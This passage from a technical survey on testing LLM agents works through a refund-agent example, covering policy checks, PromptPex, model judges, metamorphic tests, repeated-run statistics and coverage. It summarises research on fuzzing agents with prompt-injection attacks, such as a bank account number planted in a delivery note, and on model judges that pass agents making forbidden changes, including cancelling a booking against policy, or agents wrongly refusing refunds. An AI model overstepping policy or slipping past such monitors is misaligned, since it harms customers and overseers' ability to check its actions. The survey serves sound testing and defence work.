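look_up(order)  returns  owner, price
then pay_refund(order, amount)
     where owner = signed-in customer
     and   amount ≤ price
```

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents a language called Agent-C, which translates similar rules into first-order logic. Its rules can refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the current state of a tool, but only through functions the tool's developer provides. If the refund tool has no function that returns past refunds on an order, an Agent-C rule can't check whether the order was already refunded in an earlier conversation.

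Other rules depend on the meaning of a message. A customer might approve a refund by writing "fine, go on then", which software can't recognise as approval just by comparing values. Sapien lets a policy include a condition in ordinary English, which it passes to a language model. *RvLLM* (2025) uses a specification language in which each basic condition has an English description written by an expert in the field. The logic that combines the conditions is exact, but deciding whether a description fits the case still requires judgement.

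The table applies these languages to the refund agent.

| Rule | What the check needs | Can a policy language state it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an order before refunding it | The order of the calls | Yes |
| Pay no more than the order's price | A value from an earlier call | Yes |
| Don't repeat a refund from last week | Stored data | Yes, if the tool provides it |
| Wait for the customer's yes | The meaning of a message | Only by relying on interpretation |
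| Refund items that arrived damaged | The condition of the item | Only if someone has recorded it |

Systems that enforce a policy during a run can also miss failures to act. They can block a forbidden call, but if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, there is no call to block. Similarly, if the policy requires an email after every refund, a run that stops after the payment breaks no rule at that point, because the email could still follow. A tester who has the whole trajectory can check whether the email was sent.

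*PROBE* (Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how far code can check compliance with realistic policies. The researchers gave a simulated flight-booking agent 20 policies and wrote a check for each. Sixteen checks were exact conditions on tool calls, replies and the database. The other four needed judgement, for example about whether the customer had explicitly confirmed a booking, and at first relied partly on a language model. After comparing the checks with human labels, the researchers rescored all their methods using only exact checks.

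Those checks also served as the oracle for an automated search. The team trained a small model to play the customer, with larger rewards for more serious violations. To encourage the model to find new violations, they gave it full credit the first time the agent broke a given policy in a conversation, half credit the second time and none after that. According to the exact checks, the trained testers exposed violations of about 11 of the 20 policies, while a fixed set of conversations exposed violations of one.

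Someone still has to write the policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to translate system prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for access rules, with a separate step in the loop to criticise the result. An ordinary program can then enforce the policy exactly. But a policy can be free of logical errors and still misstate what the developer meant. If the refund prompt doesn't say whether the 30 days start at purchase or delivery, the translated policy must still use one of the two dates, and it may not be the one the developer intended.

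### PromptPex: rules extracted from the prompt

Most developers have no policy file, only a prompt. *PromptPex* (Sharma, de Halleux and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt as the specification and generates tests from it. Its running example is a prompt that asks for the part of speech of a word in a given sentence, returned as a short tag such as JJ for an adjective.

1. A language model reads the prompt and writes an input specification, which describes a valid input. In the example, this is a sentence plus a single word from it.
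2. The model writes output rules. Each must be concrete and possible to check from the output alone, such as a rule that the reply contains only the tag.
3. It writes an inverse of each rule, which describes output that would break the rule.
4. For every rule and every inverse, it writes test inputs that fit the input specification.
5. PromptPex runs the tests on whichever models the developer is considering.
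6. A model acting as judge reads the original prompt and each output, and decides whether the output complies.

The inverse rules produce harder tests. One test uses the word "play", which can be a noun or a verb, to try to make the model return more than one tag. For the refund agent, a rule might be that every refusal includes a reason, and its inverse that a refusal includes none. A test based on the inverse could be an angry refund demand sent long after the deadline that ends with "just tell me yes or no".

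In the early 2025 experiments, the team used eight prompts from public sources, for tasks such as classifying news articles and extracting names from text. GPT-4o wrote the specifications and tests and also judged the outputs. For the baseline, GPT-4o wrote tests directly from the prompt, with detailed instructions to make them valid, varied and difficult. The table shows the percentage of tests that produced non-compliant output, averaged over the eight prompts.

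| Model under test | Baseline | PromptPex, all tests | PromptPex, from rules | PromptPex, from inverse rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 11 | 13 | 4 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5 (3 billion) | 16 | 28 | 24 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 50 | 51 | 48 | 56 |

PromptPex produced 5.5 points more failures than the baseline on average, but more than half of that advantage came from one prompt, which extracts names and topics from a text. Without that prompt, the average advantage was about three points. Of the 32 combinations of prompt and model, PromptPex did better in 18, the baseline in seven, and they tied in seven. The team ran each test only once per model, with enough randomness that some of the small differences could be due to chance.

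The number of failures is also an imperfect measure of a test's quality, because replies that the judge fails by mistake raise it too. By the tool's own check, 73 per cent of the failing tests used valid inputs, and the rest used inputs outside the specification. The models tested are now old and mostly very small, so the failure rates are a poor guide to current software, although the method doesn't depend on those models.

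In this form, PromptPex handles prompts that take a single piece of text. It doesn't support multi-turn conversations or generate retrieved documents to go with a test. It could test a prompt that drafts the shop's refusal emails, but it couldn't check whether the refund agent looked up the right order first.

### When one model writes the test and marks it

In these experiments, GPT-4o extracted the rules, wrote the tests and judged the replies. If it misreads an instruction, the same misreading can affect all three steps, and every test will pass. For example, if it interprets "within 30 days" as 30 days from purchase when the shop means 30 days from delivery, it would write tests around the wrong date and then approve replies that used it.

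PromptPex reduces this risk in two ways. The judge reads the original prompt instead of the extracted rules, so a bad extraction doesn't automatically produce a bad verdict. Developers can also read and edit the rules before generating any tests. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that models tend to favour their own output when judging, and suggest using code for some checks in future.

About 89 per cent of the extracted rules had a basis in the prompt, though a language model also made that assessment. The rest filled gaps in the prompt. For example, the prompt for classifying news didn't say whether the reply could include an explanation, and the tool added a rule forbidding one. Under Mughal and Bilal's definitions, an invented rule counts as a specification once it is written down, because people can inspect it. But until the developer has read and accepted the rule, it has no more authority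 than a guess by the model.

A missing rule is a bigger problem. The refund prompt doesn't mention double payments, so PromptPex would have no rule to generate a test from. Even if another test happened to trigger a double payment, the judge would probably pass the output, since its instructions forbid it to infer requirements the prompt doesn't state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) finds that models behave inconsistently on many requirements that developers leave out of their prompts. Tests based on the prompt therefore tend to miss an area where failures are likely.

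The judge also isn't given the input, so it can only check whether the output complies with the rules. If the word is an adjective and the model returns the tag for a noun, the output still complies with the rule to return only a tag. An offer of a £40 refund would likewise comply even if the customer had paid only £4.

Research on ordinary programs shows that a test generator can be misleading when it also writes the expected outputs. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write inputs and expected outputs for programming problems, then ran the inputs through three programs that a competition site had accepted as correct. When all three programs gave the same answer, one model's expected output matched it only 28 per cent of the time, and the other's 50 per cent.

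A common shortcut is to replace the model's expected output with that of one accepted program. Liang and colleagues found that this shortcut made a method that mutates test inputs look 9 to 15 points better than it did when the other accepted programs also checked the tests. Much of the apparent gain came from invalid inputs, on which correct programs can behave differently. Two human reviewers both classed about 94 per cent of the disputed inputs as invalid.

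These were small models on a different task, so the rates don't apply to PromptPex. The remedy probably does, because a second source for what counts as correct can reveal errors missed when checking against the first. For the refund agent, that could mean comparing the amount paid with the shop's order records, which don't depend on how the model reads the prompt.

### Comparing one run with another

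A metamorphic relation compares two or more runs, so testers don't need to know the correct answer. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a program that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing a word with a synonym that carries the same sentiment should not change the label, whatever the right label is.

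For the refund agent, a useful relation is:

```
if x2 says the same thing as x1 in different words,
then refund(x1) = refund(x2)
```

A customer might write "The kettle arrived with a cracked lid" or "When I opened the box, the kettle's lid was cracked". The tester runs both messages against the same order, each with a fresh copy of the database. If the agent pays £30 for one and nothing for the other, at least one result is wrong, even if the tester doesn't know which.

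Another relation seems equally safe but is wrong because it doesn't account for changes in the database. It requires the agent to pay the same refund each time it receives the same message. The first message should produce £30 and the second nothing, because the shop has already paid. A better relation requires the total paid after two identical messages to equal the total after one. This would catch the double refund, which the developer's prompt doesn't cover.

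The rewording relation can also raise false alarms if the rewording changes the meaning. If a model turns "cracked lid" into "faulty lid", the shop might reasonably send the customer to the manufacturer instead of paying. The relation is still valid, but the tester has applied it to two messages with different meanings.

*From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests that applied 36 relations to GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2. On average, 18 per cent of the tests failed, and the rate reached 80 per cent for some relations. Many of these failures were false alarms, either because a change to the input altered its meaning or because two different outputs were both acceptable. The tests compared outputs using a similarity score from another language model, so that model became part of the oracle.

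*Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) seems to describe the same experiments in more detail. In its question-answering tests, the similarity score caused 31 per cent of the false alarms. The researchers also repeated each of the 99,099 failing tests nine more times. About as many real failures (21 per cent) as false alarms (23 per cent) recurred in all ten runs. Repeating a test can show whether its result is stable, but a stable failure may still result from a badly chosen relation.

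Agents avoid part of this problem when their important outputs are structured. Two refund amounts can be compared exactly, for example, so no similarity score is needed. But relations still cannot detect consistent errors. If the agent refunds ten times too much however the customer words the request, the rewording relation will pass every time.

### How often model judges agree with people

Model judges are usually measured against human judgement, but people also disagree with one another. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents using phones and marked each run as a success or failure. Pairs of students agreed 88.4 per cent of the time.

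Percentage agreement can be misleading when most cases have the same label, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table compares three studies from 2026. Judges in *iPrefBench* decided whether a phone agent had met each item on a list of concrete criteria. Judges in *EUDAIMONIA* decided whether a chatbot's reply was an example of a particular kind of violation. Judges in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* looked for policy violations in recordings of agents at work.

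| Study | Judge and humans agreed | Kappa | Humans agreed with each other | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | 95.7% | 0.89 | Not compared | Not compared |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | 86.7% | 0.71 | 88.9% | 0.76 |
| *Verifiable Agent Insurance*, ClawsBench runs | 80% | 0.14 | 90% | 0.52 |

The judge did well on narrow questions about one criterion or one reply, but badly at finding rare violations in a long run. The last row comes from only 30 runs, but the judge was a committee of three recent models (Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3). The humans found violations in five runs, and the committee found one of those five. If the committee had never reported a violation, it would have agreed with the humans on 25 of the 30 runs instead of 24.

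Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested judges on a task very similar to the refund agent's, using 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop, run with the tau2-bench benchmark. The benchmark's scoring compares the final database with the correct one. The model judge reads the conversation, as it would in a deployed service that has no correct database for comparison.

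When the judge assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2 per cent of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2 per cent of conversations. In one case, the agent cancelled a booking that the airline's policy prohibited it from cancelling. The conversation was polite and ended smoothly, and the judge passed it.

Human reviewers confirmed 11 cases in which the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed at least ten of them, even when given the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed six. When given the policy, the stronger model caught all 11 but also marked most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly as failures. Eleven cases are too few for precise rates, but the first judge's leniency is hard to explain by chance.

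Not every judge errs mainly toward leniency. In *iOSWorld* (2026), a judge disagreed with human reviewers on 148 criteria for phone agents, and it was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. That judge marked one criterion at a time, while Im's judge gave a verdict on the whole conversation. If that explains the difference, a tester should ask the judge whether the customer agreed to the refund amount and whether the order belonged to that customer, instead of whether the agent handled the refund well. A judge may also do better if it can look up evidence, as LogicHunter's could.

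Im also tried a much simpler check that uses no model. It compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one, and it caught all 11 forbidden changes. However, it relied on the benchmark's answer key for the harder part, deciding whether the agent should make a change at all. A real shop would have to work that out for each customer. The check also ignores what the change was, so it would pass a refund of £400 to a customer who was due £40.

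### Are partial rules enough?

One view is that testers can find the failures that matter most without knowing the right answer. They can rule that a complaint must not run code on the server, that one customer must not receive another's money, and that payments above £100 need approval, all without deciding what the ideal reply to a complaint is. AgentFuzz found its 34 vulnerabilities with a rule of this kind. Such rules give the same result every time and take very little computation, so a fuzzer can check every run. Im's results also support this view, because comparing two facts caught changes that a model judge missed.

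Critics point out that these rules miss most of the refund agent's possible mistakes, which involve permitted tools, valid arguments and amounts below the limit. Huo and colleagues add that what counts as acceptable varies with the context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) makes a similar point about requests. "Refund my last order" is clear if the customer placed one order this month, but not if they placed two within a minute of each other. A fixed rule about the request's wording can't distinguish those cases.

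An agent can reach the correct result and still violate a policy. Im cites an analysis of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17 per cent of the calls that changed data broke a policy even though the final database was correct. The refund agent would do the same if it paid the correct amount without first asking the customer.

Whether an action is a security failure can also depend on context. If an agent sends a refund to a new bank account, this is ordinary service when the customer has changed banks, but theft when an attacker planted the account number in a delivery note. The tool call may be identical in both cases. An access policy can only tell them apart if the application records where the account number came from, and many applications don't.

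Partial rules are therefore enough when the program can check for something that distinguishes a harmful action from every legitimate one. Running an attacker's code usually meets that condition in an agent that isn't meant to run code for its users. Refunding another customer's order also meets it, provided the database records who owns each order. An undeserved refund of £99 doesn't meet it, and although the approval limit usefully caps the loss from each payment, an attacker could still collect £99 many times without breaking the rule.

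Developers can also add rules as people find new kinds of failure. If a reviewer notices that the agent has paid a refund twice, the developer can add a check on the table of past payments and apply it to every later test run. But someone has to notice the first double payment, because a fuzzer that applies only the existing rules will have marked that run as a pass.

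## What repeated runs and coverage can show

Even with a good test oracle, a fuzzer can miss a fault in an agent, because the agent may behave correctly on the one run the fuzzer observes.

### Why the same input can pass and then fail

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software that runs it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the refund agent's model gives "approve" a probability of 0.9 and "refuse" 0.1, the same complaint gets a refusal about one time in ten. Small differences between runs can grow, because each token affects the ones after it and each tool call affects what the agent reads next.

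A hosted model often gives different replies to the same input even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most probable token. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers group requests into batches for speed, and that the size of a batch can change the order of addition. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the resulting differences usually don't change the reply. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

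*The Token Not Taken* (2026) reports Thinking Machines Lab's argument that the arithmetic is often repeatable for a given batch, and that replies vary mainly because the same request lands in different batches. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this variation, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, found that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't accept a temperature setting.

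If a model always gave the same reply to the same input, failures would be easier to reproduce, but each test would still cover only one exact wording. An agent's environment also changes, for example when a web page it reads is edited. Huo and colleagues note that after a failure, developers may be unable to tell a real defect from an unlucky sample or a problem in the environment.

### A test result as an estimate

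It therefore makes sense to treat each input as having a success rate, s, which the tester estimates by running it repeatedly. If the runs are independent, then:

```
probability that all n runs succeed = s^n
```

If all n runs succeed, the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on the success rate s is 0.05^(1/n). At that rate, the probability of n successes in n runs is 5 per cent, and at any lower rate it is smaller.

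| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on success rate | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 95% |
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 10 | 74% | 26% |
| 59 | 95% | 5% |
| 299 | 99% | 1% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Runs are independent only if one cannot affect the next, so each needs a fresh copy of the database and of the agent's memory.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) accepts a prompt as stable when the agent follows the intended chain five times in a row. Five successes alone are compatible with a success rate as low as 55 per cent. Even that bound is slightly too high, because ChainFuzzer keeps repairing and rerunning a prompt until it gets five successes or exhausts its budget. A prompt that works half the time has a 3 per cent chance of passing one set of five runs, but a 27 per cent chance of passing at least one of ten sets. In a separate check, repaired prompts completed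 their chains in 95 per cent of runs, which is more reassuring, but that figure is an average and some individual prompts may do much worse.

A single observed failure shows that the failure is possible, provided the oracle is right, but showing that it is rare takes far more runs. If an input triggers a failure in one run out of 50, a fuzzer that runs the input once has a 98 per cent chance of missing it.

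Selecting inputs by their results also distorts the estimate. If a fuzzer tries 1,000 inputs once each, and each has a 1 per cent failure rate, about ten will fail, and each of those will have failed in one run out of one. To find out how often they fail, the tester has to run them again and leave out the first result.

### What the runs cost

A tester needs 299 runs without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that one input fails less than 1 per cent of the time. If one run fails, the tester needs 473 runs in total to support the same claim. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that a complex agent run on a leading model costs $5 to $15. At that price, 299 runs would cost about $1,500 to $4,500 for a single input. If each run took ten minutes, doing them one after another would take about 50 hours.

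Simple tasks are much cheaper. Bhardwaj's own experiments took 7,605 runs and cost $227, or about three cents a run, so 299 runs would cost about $9. Even so, running each of ChainFuzzer's 2,213 stable prompts 299 times would take about 660,000 agent runs, while its whole evaluation used 236,000 tool calls.

Developers often want only to find out whether a change has made the agent worse. Bhardwaj calculates that detecting a fall of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, so checking 50 scenarios at $5 to $15 a run would cost $25,000 to $75,000. That number of runs is about right if the developer already knows that the old version succeeded 90 per cent of the time, but a developer who has to measure both versions needs roughly 200 runs of each.

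A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by checking the evidence after each one and stopping once the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj reports a 78 per cent reduction. AgentAssay can also return "inconclusive", which reflects the evidence better than passing an agent after three good runs.

Another way to save money is to use more of each trajectory than its final pass-or-fail result. Bhardwaj's method turns a trajectory into a short list of numbers and compares the lists before and after a change. In his experiments, this detected changes 86 per cent of the time when pass-or-fail results detected none. A change in behaviour need not be a failure, though, so someone still has to judge whether it is one. The results come from one independent researcher's technical report, and other teams would need to repeat them.

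### Users, fuzzers and attackers

A bound from 299 runs of one complaint applies only to that complaint, on that version of the agent. Let p(x) be the failure rate on input x, u(x) the share of users' requests that are x, and f(x) the share of the fuzzer's requests that are x. Three different quantities are then of interest:

```
failure rate for users        = sum over x of u(x) · p(x)
failure rate in the fuzzer    = sum over x of f(x) · p(x)
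failure rate for an attacker  = the largest p(x) the attacker can find
```

A tester can estimate how often the agent fails for users by drawing 299 requests at random from its real traffic and running each once. If none fails, the failure rate over such requests is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, as long as future users ask for similar things. The fuzzer's failure rate can't be used for this estimate, because a fuzzer deliberately generates unusual requests and concentrates on the kinds that have already caused problems.

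Neither average is a good measure of the risk from an attacker. Suppose that one request in 100,000 always makes the refund agent pay a stranger's claim. A random sample of users' requests will almost certainly miss it. The failure rate for users is only 0.001 per cent, but an attacker who finds that request will succeed every time they send it.

Attackers can also retry. If an attack works 1 per cent of the time, 299 independent attempts give a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A failure rate that sounds low for a customer service tool may therefore offer little protection if nobody limits the number of attempts.

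### Estimating what a fuzzer has missed

Research on ordinary software offers a way to estimate how much a fuzzer has left to find. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing like a survey of wildlife, in which each new kind of behaviour, such as a new path through the code, counts as a species. The residual risk is the probability that the next generated input will reveal a new one. The Good-Turing estimator approximates it as:

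```
number of species seen exactly once / number of runs
```

Suppose a tester sends the shop agent 10,000 generated requests and groups the runs by the sequence of tools called. If three sequences have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next request will produce a new sequence is about 3 in 10,000. The estimate uses sequences seen only once because when there are many of them, there are probably others that haven't occurred yet.

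In one example from *STADS*, the estimated chance of a discovery after 100 hours was about 2 in 100 million. An estimate that low requires tens of millions of runs. If an agent took ten seconds per run, 50 million runs would take almost 16 years on one machine.

This method can tolerate the model's randomness, because the tester can count runs instead of distinct inputs. A bigger problem is that the simple estimate treats every run as a draw from the same source, whereas AgentFuzz and AgentVigil change what they generate based on earlier results. A long period without discoveries may mean only that the fuzzer is stuck on one kind of request. Feedback-driven fuzzers for ordinary software have this problem too.

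Deciding what counts as a species is also hard. If every new sentence counts as one, the agent will produce new species forever. If only the sequence of tools counts, a run that pays the right customer is the same species as one that pays the wrong customer. A run can also belong to a familiar species and still contain a failure that the oracle misses.

The estimate also depends on who is searching. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the guarantee to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. The job-listing researchers' automated generator missed 10 of the 12 SQL injection attacks that human analysts carried out on applications using GPT-4, so a low residual risk for that generator would have been weak evidence that the applications were safe from human attackers. For an LLM application, the estimate is better suited to deciding when a particular fuzzer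 is no longer worth running.

### What code coverage misses

Code coverage is the share of lines or branches that ran. It includes the refund agent's code for parsing replies, calling tools and handling errors, but not the model's decisions. If one customer asks whether a cracked kettle qualifies for a refund and another asks about a kettle they dropped, the model could answer yes to the first and no to the second, or the reverse, and the application would run the same lines.

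*VeriGrey* gives a similar example with a coding agent. Reading a file and changing one are very different actions, but the agent's code for choosing and calling a tool can be the same for both.

Coverage is still good evidence of what nobody has tested. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured the coverage of developers' own tests in ten popular open-source agents. In code whose behaviour depends on the model's output, the tests reached an average of 44 per cent of lines and 41 per cent of branches. The share of lines ranged from 5 per cent in RD-Agent to 93 per cent in Kimi Code. The researchers also planted small faults in the code, and the tests detected an average of 34 per cent of them.

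Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which generates tests with realistic data and correctly prepared components. Its tests covered more of this code than those of four other generators and caught 43 of 250 past bugs, while the best of the other generators caught two. Better preparation could have increased both the coverage and the number of bugs found, so the comparison doesn't show that higher coverage caused the improvement.

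*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) cites an older study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, which found that among test sets of the same size, coverage was not strongly correlated with how well they detected faults. Larger sets tend to have higher coverage and find more faults, which can make coverage look like a better predictor than it is.

### Coverage of behaviour

Several teams have instead proposed measuring what the agent does. *VeriGrey* looks for new sequences of tool calls and counts the arguments as part of the sequence. It creates more variants of attacks that lead the agent to call a new tool or make a new transition from one tool to another. In tests on AgentDojo with GPT-4.1, this feedback raised the share of attackers' goals achieved from 60 to 71 per cent. On the hardest goals, which often take several steps, the share rose from 22 to 43 per cent.

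This is evidence that tool sequences can guide a search, but weaker evidence for using them to decide when testing is complete. *VeriGrey* also gives the tool calls to the model that rewrites each attack, so some of the gain may come from information about why the last attempt failed. There is also no fixed number of sequences to cover, because a new file name in an argument makes a new sequence.

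*FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets a total against which to measure coverage in systems where several agents work together. A language model reads the source code and prompts, then lists the tasks each agent might perform and the orders in which the agents might act. In 16 applications, FLARE covered 91.1 per cent of the individual agents' behaviours, compared with 90.1 per cent for the baselines. It covered 96.9 per cent of the interactions between agents, compared with 87.4 per cent for the baselines.

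FLARE found 61 failures specific to such systems and five crashes, whereas the baselines found only two to six crashes. The small difference in coverage is unlikely to explain the large difference in failures. FLARE also judges whether each run met a specification that it extracted from the code and prompts, so it can detect failures that don't cause a crash. A coverage score of 91 per cent means that the tests covered 91 per cent of a list that a model wrote, and that list may leave out the behaviour that matters.

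*When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that store facts between conversations and may later retrieve the wrong one, such as a customer's old address. Its fuzzer, U-Fuzz, changes either the question or the stored facts. It keeps a test for further work if the agent retrieves a fact that no earlier test had reached, or retrieves facts in a new pattern. With the same number of runs, U-Fuzz found more distinct failures than the other methods in the study. Meng and colleagues conclude that, to find failures, tests need to produce new patterns of retrieval among facts already reached as well as reach many of the stored facts.

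Other proposals count different things:

- Bhardwaj combines coverage of tools, decision paths, states, boundary cases and models.
- *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) measures how much of a list of documented behaviours the tests cover, and plants faults separately to see whether the tests detect them.
- Neuron coverage counts the units inside a neural network that a set of tests activates. *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) calls its use on language models "largely unexplored", and it requires access to the model's internals.
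- Tambon and Chenouard (2026), in *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, measure coverage of the prompt from which a model generated some code. Tests guided by it found over 30 per cent more faults than tests guided by code coverage, but the software under test was the generated code, not an agent.

In August 2026, Huo and colleagues found no widely accepted standard for deciding whether an agent has been tested enough. Developers choose their own unusual cases, samples of trajectories and acceptable failure rates. Researchers could test a proposed coverage measure by building many test sets of equal size and checking whether those with higher coverage detect more planted faults. They would also need to repeat the runs. An agent that completes a tool sequence once without failing has covered it, but one success shows only that its success rate on that sequence is probably above 5 per cent.

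### When the model changes

A result can also go out of date while the application's code stays the same, because every estimate described so far applies to one version of the model. *AI Assurance* (2026) says that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it, and retire versions within 12 to 18 months.

Xu and Wu measured how success rates on individual test items change when a developer changes only the model's name. They took 900 items from public benchmarks and ran each 50 times on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted an item as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant.

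| Change of model | Type of item | Change in average score (points) | Items reliably better (%) | Items reliably worse (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0 | 15.0 |
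| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

Some items got worse even when the average rose. The 3.9-point fall in instruction following almost disappeared when scoring ignored small differences in format. A person reading the replies might not have noticed those differences, but a parser that expects an exact format could fail on them.

The study also shows that comparing single runs is a poor way to detect declines. Across all the comparisons, including a direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 202 results were reliably worse. In one randomly chosen run per model, only 87 of these changed from right to wrong. Another 88 results changed from right to wrong without a reliable decline, although some of them may have got slightly worse.

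These percentages probably overstate the change in a typical application, because Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models often gave mixed results. But developers can't easily tell which tests need repeating. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates of other models and found that no single signal, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which answers would get worse.

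Both studies used benchmark questions, so they don't show how often a failure found by a fuzzer persists after an update. The AgentVigil experiments are more relevant, since the benchmark's unchanged attacks succeeded more often on a later release of o3-mini. But the overall success rate doesn't show how many of the attacks that originally succeeded still worked.

Measuring persistence properly would require repeated runs on both versions. Suppose a saved attack works 20 per cent of the time and the fuzzer recorded its one success. The next run will probably fail even if the update made no difference, and a developer could easily conclude that the update fixed the problem. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and interprets this as a sign of a silent change by the provider. Ordinary variation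 between replies could also explain it.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and past failures, and running it whenever the model, the prompts or the document collection changes. The developer should record each case's failure rate on the old model before the provider retires it, so that the new model's results can be compared with it.

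Checks in the application's own code need fewer repeated runs. A rule that blocks refunds above £100 without a recorded approval works the same way whichever model requests the refund, and a tester can verify it by calling the refund tool directly. The parser in front of that rule still needs testing again when the model changes, because a new model may send arguments in a form the old one never used, as Qwen3 did with its incomplete tool calls in LangChain.
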